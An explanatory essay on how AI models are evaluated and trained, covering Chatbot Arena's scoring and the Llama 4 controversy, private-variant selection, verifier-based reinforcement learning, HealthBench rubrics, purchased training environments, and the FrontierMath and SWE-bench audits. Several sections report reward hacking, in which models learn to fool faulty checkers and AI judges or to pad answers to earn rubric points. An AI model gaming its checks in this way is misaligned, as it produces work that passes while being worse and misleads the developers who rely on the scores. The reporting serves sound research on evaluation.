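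Arena scores models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to fit reward models, because a simple count of wins would favour models that met weak opponents. It puts the scores on a scale borrowed from chess. A model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of the votes that aren't ties, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

The formula can rank two models that have never been compared directly. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it infers that A is better than C. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), a detailed audit of the site, explains when this inference is safe. The votes must be a fair sample of how each model performs, and a chain of shared opponents must connect every model to every other. Users must also keep asking for roughly the same kinds of work, because a model that wins at one kind of task may lose at another.

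Users' requests have changed considerably. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that Arena retires early keeps a score it earned on the older mix of prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. When they removed one model halfway through, as the tasks were changing, the final ranking was completely different.

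Voters pick the winner of each battle, but Arena decides which models they see, how often and for how long. In 2025 it showed the strongest models more often to make the site more pleasant to use. Its policy let it retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer models, or if more than three providers offered a better model at the same or a lower price.

### Llama 4

In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download. One of them, Maverick, immediately ranked second on Arena, which puzzled users who had found it worse than lower-ranked models. The model on Arena was a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta's announcement had called an experimental chat version "optimized for conversationality". A company spokesperson said that Meta experimented with all types of custom variants.

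Arena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles, promised to update its rules and added the downloadable version of the model, which ranked 32nd.

Meta had acted much like a carmaker that prepares an unusually light car for laboratory tests, although it disclosed this where a close reader would notice. The gap between second and 32nd place is unusually direct evidence that Meta had shaped a model to suit the measure, because both versions came from Meta and had the same name.

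### What the audit found

*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared later that month. Singh and colleagues had compiled records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most came from data Arena had published. The team also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models entered under anonymous labels.

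Meta had 27 of these private variants on the main site in the run-up to Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten on the main site, and academic labs had none. A developer could see how each variant scored, then release only the best one.

The audit also estimated how much data each developer received. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt sent to that model, so the team based its estimates on each developer's share of battles. OpenAI received about 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from Reka, a small startup, exceeded 3.3%. Private variants also brought in data. When the team ran three instead of one, its share of the prompts rose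 from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Arena had almost stopped using 205 of the 243 models in battles, without giving notice, while its code listed only 47 as retired. The two groups must overlap, since they total more than 243. The lack of notice is a stronger complaint than the team's claim that open models suffered most, because Arena had retired 88% to 89% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones, a modest difference.

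To measure how much training on the data helped, the team trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Samples from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and the training was otherwise identical. The team tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena had selected from its users' questions. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the three scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively, so the Arena data had not made the model better overall.

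Old prompts are useful partly because users send them again. Of the prompts the team received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. These repeats weaken the argument by Arena's supporters that a test with new questions every day would be hard to train for. The experiment does not show that any developer trained on Arena data in this way, though Singh and colleagues think it likely.

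Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, an AI developer that competes on the leaderboard. They disclose that the study began after they noticed that Arena was showing Cohere's model Aya Expanse less often than proprietary ones. Cohere would benefit from limits on larger rivals. Outsiders can check many of the battle counts against public data, but they can't check the training experiment, which used a private Cohere dataset for the rest of its training data.

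### The best of 27

Suppose a developer submits several variants that are all equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus some luck. After about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is roughly 10 points, which means that about two-thirds of scores land within 10 points of the truth. If the developer publishes only the highest, the score it can expect to publish is

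true score + standard error × c,

where c is the average height of the tallest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.00 for 27. Publishing the best of 10 therefore adds about 15 points, and the best of 27 about 20, although no variant is better than the rest. Bond issuers gained in the same way when they asked several agencies for a rating and published the highest.

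The bonus shrinks as the chosen variant collects new votes. If Arena pools these with the original votes, the 20-point bonus falls to about 10 points when there are as many new votes as original ones, and to about 2 points when there are nine times as many.

Real variants differ, however, so a developer can keep the part of the gain that isn't luck. Suppose the true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The combined standard deviation is √(20² + 10²), or about 22 points, so the best of 27 will score about 45 points above the average. Differences in true scores account for four-fifths of the variance, so about 36 of those points will remain however many new votes are cast.

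Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model that had performed about equally in Cohere's own tests. Those scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

### Arena's reply

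Within days, LMArena published *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which objects to a simulation in which private testing raised a score by 100 points. It argues that the effect was that large because of a spread the researchers had picked. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. This is reasonable for luck alone, since the formula above gives about 14. But the simulation also let the variants differ in true quality, so the two sides were partly calculating different things. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is also inconsistent about its own result, giving 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box and about 50 points for 20 variants in the text.

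Arena thinks developers should choose the variant voters like best, and doesn't deny that they can gain by doing so. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This defence is fair when the public gets the winning variant, but the public did not get it in the case of Llama 4.

Arena pointed out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a developer who can withdraw the lower score still benefits from that noise.

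Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January, it said, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues count four on the main leaderboard, all entered for their experiments. They suspect that only some developers knew about private testing, because no academic laboratory used it. This is weak evidence, because academic laboratories also have fewer unreleased models to test.

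Arena objected to the training experiment because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, with no human voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That correlation doesn't guarantee that a model trained on Arena prompts would gain as much with real voters. The two sides also disagreed about whether open models received 8.8% or 40.9% of the battles, mostly because they defined "open" differently. The paper's final figures are 8.9% for fully open-source models and 38.6% when open-weight models are included.

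Singh and colleagues proposed five reforms. The table sets them beside the rules that Arena (2026) last updated on 30 April.

| Proposed reform | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no withdrawals | Only for models already public. Developers may withdraw unreleased models, and Arena gives them the results privately |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | No fixed cap. Any developer may test several, if the system has room |
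| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Give more battles to pairs whose order is uncertain | Public models usually get equal exposure, with extra for new and leading ones |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

In 2025 Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the resulting score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The 2026 rule covers every model tested anonymously before release, but requires only "enough" new votes. A developer that previews a model on Arena just before release must now confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model, which directly addresses the Llama 4 problem.

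Arena says it reweights votes so that showing some models more often does not bias the scores. Reweighting can correct for unequal exposure, but it can't bring back the scores of variants that a developer withdrew. Arena still gives developers the conversations from their private tests, so a developer that tests many variants probably collects more data than one that tests few.

### Voters, experts and attention

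Arena's founders have given practical and democratic reasons for relying on the public. ZDNet Korea reports that Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder, told an interviewer he had asked experts to judge models and almost all had said they had no time. It also reports co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos's argument that people can have valuable opinions without a doctorate. Arena's users ask their own questions, in more than 100 languages, instead of relying on expert test writers to decide in advance which questions matter. They can also reject an answer that is correct but useless to them. Singh and colleagues, who have criticized Arena, wrote in conference slides that large-scale evaluation by users can provide a valuable signal if it is "done right".

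The voters are not a cross-section of the public. The founders expected most of them to be enthusiasts and researchers. One release of 33,000 Arena conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. According to the newsletter Interconnects, voters were also widely thought to mark models down for refusing a request, which would penalise a developer for caution even when the refusal was justified.

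A harsher criticism is that voters don't check the answers. Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in saying so because it is in a related business, claims that people skim for two seconds and click on whatever looks better, so style matters more than accuracy. Some voters surely read carefully. But a blind vote can only remove the influence of a model's name. Someone who asks a medical question because they don't know the answer may still be unable to tell which of two confidently worded replies is wrong.

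*Gaming the Arena*, by Hind (2025), a media scholar at the University of Manchester, focuses more on how the contest affects the industry than on who votes. Hind argues that companies want high places on Arena because rankings attract attention from AI specialists and others, which helps the companies sell products. When Demis Hassabis presented Gemini 2.5 Pro at a Google event in May 2025, he announced that it led every category on the leaderboard. According to ZDNet Korea's account of Hind's argument, small changes in rank come to look like progress, and developers concentrate on narrowly beating the leader. Hind compares user votes to newspaper circulation and television ratings, which measured the attention those industries sold.

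Hind's study is a close reading of the platform and doesn't measure how developers train their models. Hassabis's boast could reflect work that Google would have done anyway. The experimental Maverick is better evidence for Hind's argument, because Meta built one version that did well in the contest and released a different one.

### The company

Arena first ran on grants and donations, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*, and nearly closed in its first year for lack of support. It became a company in April 2025, the same month that Llama 4 and the audit came out. In May it announced that it had raised $100 million from investors at a valuation of $600 million. In that announcement, LMArena promised to always be "a neutral, open, community-driven space".

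Arena launched its first paid product, AI Evaluations, in September 2025. It gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analysis of how models perform, based on users' votes. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use Arena's evaluations to refine their models. In January 2026 Arena raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, in a round led by the venture firm Felicis and the University of California's investment office. Annualised revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, was then about $30 million and had reached $100 million by June. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the company raised another $200 million in October, at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

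Like credit rating agencies, Arena is now paid by companies that it grades. The comparison is imperfect, since customers buy analysis rather than a place on the leaderboard, and blind voters don't know which companies are customers. Nobody has published evidence that payment affects a model's rank. Commercial pressure is more likely to affect Arena's rules. A cap on private variants or a ban on withdrawing them would be least welcome to the large developers that Arena hopes to sell to, and it has adopted neither.

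Arena's policy says that anyone can audit the leaderboard with publicly released data. But when *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (September 2026) needed Arena votes, the latest public release held 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. Arena had reported 50 million votes by January. An outsider would struggle to repeat the 2025 audit for the models now at the top.

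With its October funding, Arena introduced a ranking for alignment, meaning how well a model keeps to what people want from it. The company said "the world needs a neutral third party" to measure this, according to a statement published in Spanish in Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*. The ranking covers unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports that several OpenAI models lead the preliminary version, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Arena chose which kinds of misconduct count in this ranking, whereas each voter on the original leaderboard decides what "better" means.

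## Verifiers, rubrics and purchased training environments

Arena's rankings come from people's opinions. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer without human judgment, and developers now use such checks to train models as well as to test them. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The method works like RLHF but replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program or model that checks whether an answer is correct and returns a reward.

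### From a passed check to a changed model

The model makes several attempts at a task, and the verifier usually returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, set out a common rule for updating the model from these rewards, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek popularised with its R1 model. It compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

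If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one has −0.58, so training makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less so. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Developers want tasks that their model solves only some of the time. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI. Several wanted tasks that the model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solved it about 70% of the time.

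### A coding task with an insecure solution

Suppose a model must write a function that finds a customer's orders by surname. The tests run the function on five surnames and compare its output with the right answers. The model makes four attempts.

| Attempt | Passes the tests | Readable | Secure | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | +0.58 |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | +0.58 |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | +0.58 |
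| D | No | Yes | Yes | −1.73 |

Attempt C pastes whatever the user types straight into a database command, so an attacker could type a command of their own. Training rewards C as much as A, and pushes the model away from D, whose only fault might be listing the orders in the wrong sequence. If insecure code is easier to get working, it will pass the tests more often and the model will learn to write it more often, even though the tests don't reward insecurity itself.

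The person who wrote the five tests decided that only output would count. That could be an engineer at the developer or a contractor at a supplier. If the task comes from a real software project, it may be a programmer who never imagined the tests would be used to train a model. The developer then chose to use the task without adding a security check. The training signal can therefore leave out security even if nobody decided it was unimportant. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests while some are better engineered, a difference that is hard to grade automatically.

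The same five tests could also produce a score on a leaderboard. Suppliers sell the tasks and their checkers together with an environment, a simulated workspace where the model can run code or click buttons. A developer can use the package for training or as a benchmark. An employee of one supplier estimated that requests for training outnumbered requests for benchmarking by ten or twenty to one.

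Developers who wanted a better benchmark score used to need training examples that resembled the test, but now they can train directly on the kind of check the benchmark uses. A held-out test set still stops the model from memorising answers, but it gives less protection against a faulty checker. If the same kind of checker marks both training and test, a trick that fools it in training will also raise the test score, even on tasks the model has never seen.

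### Checkers that models learn to fool

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and found many errors in the verifiers used for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Some researchers had assumed that RLVR would be hard to game because a model can't persuade a compiler to accept broken code. Mathematics checkers sometimes reject correct answers. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Coding tests more often accept wrong answers. An automated attacker found an incorrect repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified. Researchers have also got AI judges to approve a reply consisting of a single colon.

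Random errors do less damage than these figures suggest. Suppose a checker passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones, with no pattern. Correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so correct answers still earn 0.7 more. In general, the difference is

1 − rate of false passes − rate of false failures.

In theory, training still goes in the right direction, only more slowly, as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which cuts the difference between the two acceptance rates to 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

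Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In a set of arithmetic tasks, researchers made the checker accept wrong answers containing the word "python". The model trained with this checker got 0.6% of the tasks right, compared with 85.6% when trained with a sound checker. When a similar trick worked only half the time, the model did not learn it. In another experiment, the AI judge often gave credit for phrases that sounded like the start of an argument, and 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

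*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether training tolerates a faulty checker or amplifies its faults. Gupta and Joshi think that separating random errors from exploitable ones reconciles most of the conflicting results. The direction of the error also matters. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested deliberately degraded checkers and found that damage grew 2.3 times as steeply with the size of the error when a checker leaned towards accepting answers as when it leaned towards rejecting them.

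A developer who watches only the reward may not notice that a model is getting worse at the intended task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that average reward can rise while performance on that task falls, and proposes correcting the training with audits of a sample of answers. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports a similar problem that its developers caught when they used its checker for training. The agent had learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code, which caused the AI judge to pass them wrongly. Adding a general check on style stopped this.

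Developers can also look for faults in the checker before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing it with many bad answers to see which ones it accepts. A second model can also judge whether an answer does what the user wanted, but *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) points out that running it throughout training takes extra memory and computing power. The second model can also make mistakes. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to gaming as the most important quality in an environment, although models had become less prone to gaming over the previous year. One supplier said it took "many many iterations" to get a task right.

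### HealthBench: 48,562 criteria

No program can check whether a reply to a worried parent is good medical advice. For tasks like this, developers use a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria that a grader uses to score an answer. The best-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025. According to *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025), it has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria developed by 262 physicians from 60 countries. Most of the conversations are synthetic, and 85% are in English.

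Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for behaviour such as dangerous advice. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks which criteria an answer meets. The score is the total points for those criteria divided by the most an answer could earn.

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever. A rubric gives 10 points for saying when the baby needs urgent care and 3 points each for four smaller things, such as advice on fluids. A short answer that only says when to get urgent care scores 10 out of 22, or 45%. A long answer that covers the four smaller things but never mentions urgent care scores 12, or 55%.

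OpenAI checked its grader, GPT-4.1, by asking physicians to judge the same answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 judgements OpenAI released. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709, a score that weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally and is 1 for a perfect match. It agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as physicians' agreement with one another. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, mostly because of something particular to each case rather than because some doctors were stricter than others. When a conversation left out relevant context, the odds of disagreement more than doubled, but this explained only a small part of the total.

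A grader that agrees with doctors about as often as doctors agree with each other can reasonably substitute for one doctor. But the released judgements cover only 34 general criteria, so they provide little evidence of how well GPT-4.1 applies the thousands written for single conversations. A later check, in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, was more favourable. GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' final verdict on 189 of 197 items, after the researchers had removed five with conflicting rubrics. The two physicians rarely disagreed, which suggests that these items were clearer.

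*GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing benchmark, criticises HealthBench for not explaining why one criterion is worth more than another and for not linking its criteria to medical evidence. OpenAI chose the physicians, the grader and the scoring formula, and its own o3 model led the first results with 0.60, ahead of xAI's Grok 3 (0.54) and Google's Gemini 2.5 (0.52), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI's models also outscored answers written by doctors, though the company acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chatbot replies. A company that defines good medical advice is likely to build models that fit its definition, though these results don't show that the test favoured OpenAI's models. OpenAI now uses HealthBench to assess ChatGPT's health answers, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT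 health improvements*.

### Training on the rubric

HealthBench began as a test, but researchers have also used it for training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained models on 4,000 of its conversations and tested them on the other 1,000. Two other studies examined the effects of using medical rubrics as the training signal.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) comes from Scale AI, a company that sells training data. The researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model with either a weak or a strong AI grader, then had three leading models recheck the grader's verdicts. At regular intervals, they examined the criteria on which the model had just started earning credit. With the weak grader, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits near the start of medical training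 and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

A better grader therefore helped, but it could not make up for what the rubrics left out. AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained with the strong grader. The rubrics mostly gave credit for mentioning things, and training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

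*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage to adding up rubric points. Medical training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. On a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in text.

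Saying when a baby needs urgent care takes medical judgement, while a reminder about fluids is easy to produce. If both earn points at a fixed rate, the model can raise its score most easily by adding reminders. Shortening the answers by 42% didn't fix the problem. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model (β in RLHF) helped only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

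The researchers then grouped related criteria and gave points for a group only if the answer met all of them. In the fever example, combining the urgent advice with two of the smaller criteria makes a group worth 16 points. The long answer now gets only the 6 points outside the group, or 27%, while an answer that completes the group gets 73%. Grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also gives no points for a group if the answer does something like delaying urgent care. It raised the physician-criteria score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

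AI judges did the scoring in both studies, and the models were much smaller than commercial ones. A commercial developer would also combine rubrics with other reward signals, which might limit the damage. Even so, the grouping experiment shows that whoever picks the scoring formula can change a model's behaviour without changing the experts' criteria.

### Buying environments and expertise

Many developers buy their tasks and rubrics. Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and Handshake, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now also sell environments. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counts more than 35 newer companies that specialise in them. The buyers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the main Chinese developers, and several buyers also build environments in-house.

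Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. A buyer who wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

Total spending on training environments is uncertain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. The venture capital firm Wing VC estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic is the largest buyer but spends only tens of millions of dollars a year. Forbes reported that the six biggest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that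 this covers many kinds of data work, with no separate figure for environments.

Mercor's finances are better documented. The Information obtained a financial document showing revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop general AI models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises the report and adds that Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs training environments.

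The contractors include Alice Chiao, a doctor who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She invents questions based on cases from her career and corrects answers that are misleading, alarmist or unsafe (Gold, 2026, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*). Mercor's experts consult others in their field before writing their rubrics. Some earn hundreds of dollars an hour.

Outsiders know the general types of environment but can rarely see the tasks or graders. Barber and Denain give copies of Airbnb, Excel and a Bloomberg financial terminal as examples. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a PowerPoint clone sold with a rubric that consultants or designers might write. It also reports that suppliers buy companies' old code, including bugs and the engineers' fixes, to make programming tasks. Some Chinese developers have reportedly bought exactly the same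 products as OpenAI and Anthropic. Exclusive deals prevent this, but a supplier can still use what it learned from one customer to build a similar product for another.

### Influence and control

Suppliers and experts probably influence how models behave, because they write the tasks and decide in detail what counts as success. If several companies buy the same rubric, one consultant's taste in slides could end up in all their models. Mistakes can spread the same way. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, 61.9% of the software tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the correct repair.

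Developers, however, decide what to order and what to do with it. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry, says that developers have begun to calculate the return on purchased data and to blacklist suppliers whose data is a mess. They also run ablations, comparing the results of training with and without the data. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training on a single task uses about $2,400 of computing power, more than most tasks cost to buy, so developers have a financial reason to be selective. A supplier often doesn't know whether its customer used an environment for reinforcement learning or just to generate examples. Mercor gets nine-tenths of its revenue from AI developers, so resisting what they want would be risky.

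Individual graders have even less power. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert said that the client on her project, a leading AI developer, sharply cut the time allowed for each task. Graders who ran over went unpaid, and the number of people competing for the work tripled. Graders in that position can correct an answer, but they can't insist on a better rubric.

Developers therefore have most of the deliberate control, but an ablation reveals only the effects that a developer thinks to measure. If the purchased coding tasks raise a model's pass rate, the comparison will look like a success even if the model has started writing more code like attempt C. A supplier can change a model's behaviour this way without intending to and without the buyer noticing. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to train copies of one model on different suppliers' tasks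 and examine qualities that none of the graders scored, such as security. Developers have the models and purchased tasks to do this, but outsiders generally don't.

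## Who pays for, owns and retires the main AI benchmarks

Outsiders can rarely inspect the tasks that developers buy for training, so they judge the finished models mostly by published benchmarks. Developers often have some control over these benchmarks too. Chatbot Arena earns money from companies it ranks. A developer can also pay for a test, own its questions, design the software that runs it or persuade others to drop it. Most of the cases below show clear evidence of such power, but much weaker evidence that anyone misused it.

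### OpenAI's stake in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days. The research organisation Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, with contributions from more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch did not publish the problems. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them, but on 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%. The public did not learn until then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

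Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. OpenAI had access to all the problems and solutions except for a planned held-out set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement and received only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work. Many never heard this, and Epoch accepts that it should have told them systematically.

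Critics wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, as saying there was "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on them. OpenAI had not yet answered the magazine's question about it. A developer that holds the answers has an advantage even if it keeps such a promise. It can score dozens of experimental versions of a model and keep the changes that help, while its competitors must wait for Epoch to run the test.

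Besiroglu also said that Epoch had a held-out set, unseen by OpenAI, that let it verify results independently. Epoch AI later explained that it was still finalising this set of 50 problems, and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. A set this small can reveal crude cheating but not a modest advantage. If a model solved 25% of the 250 problems for which OpenAI had solutions and 15% of the 50 for which it didn't, the ten-point difference would be about 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be luck.

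In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and got about 10%. Epoch said OpenAI's higher score might have come from more computing power, a better harness or a different selection of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had demonstrated in December. Later evidence suggests that OpenAI did not train on the answers. In January 2026 Epoch reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had been tested on Tier 4, a harder set that OpenAI had also commissioned. The model solved 5 of the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, and 10 of the 20 whose solutions it did not. This evidence is not conclusive about o3, because it comes from a small number of problems and a later model.

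Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) accompanied an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Outsiders could hardly have found those errors, because they couldn't see the questions.

### OpenAI and the SWE-bench tests

OpenAI has had even more influence over how long a benchmark lasts. Academic researchers released SWE-bench in 2023. Each task gives a model a bug report from a public software project, and hidden tests check its fix. Some tests rejected good fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and kept 500. AI developers soon reported results on this smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, with each major model release.

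In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the bug report. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix failed if the model had chosen another name.

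If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The record was 80.9%, so progress might have slowed because few tasks remained that a model could fairly pass.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their official fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

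Outsiders could check some of this, because the tasks are public and anyone with access to the models can prompt them in a similar way. But OpenAI's announcement gave a few worked examples and did not list the 82 faulty tasks, so checking the 59.4% would mean hiring engineers to repeat the audit. The audit also covered only tasks that a model had often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and miss tests that were too lenient. Gupta and Joshi's review had already shown that some incorrect repairs pass the tests.

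OpenAI had a commercial reason to change tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record on the old one, at 80.9%, while OpenAI had just claimed the lead on SWE-bench Pro, the test it now recommended. This is a good reason to want an independent audit, even though the old test's faults are real.

OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted about five months. Scale AI had released the benchmark with 731 public tasks in several programming languages, and the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after another audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher who reviewed the agents' findings judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers looked at each of the 286 tasks, and the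 count came to 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. The true share could be higher, because the detailed review left out the other 445 tasks.

The engineers judged only 65.9% of the tasks sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks worth at least 14 percentage points. Some of these had lenient tests, which an incomplete repair can pass. The engineers considered leniency the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, which leaves about 5 points to explain. Some models may have guessed the hidden requirements, but there is also evidence of copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, which are records of past code changes.

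OpenAI didn't own SWE-bench Pro and couldn't stop anyone from using it. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, would track the benchmark on its public dashboard. OpenAI's advice mattered because the company is a leading developer and could afford to check. Its two audits required more than 2,200 separate reviews by software engineers, which few university groups could pay for.

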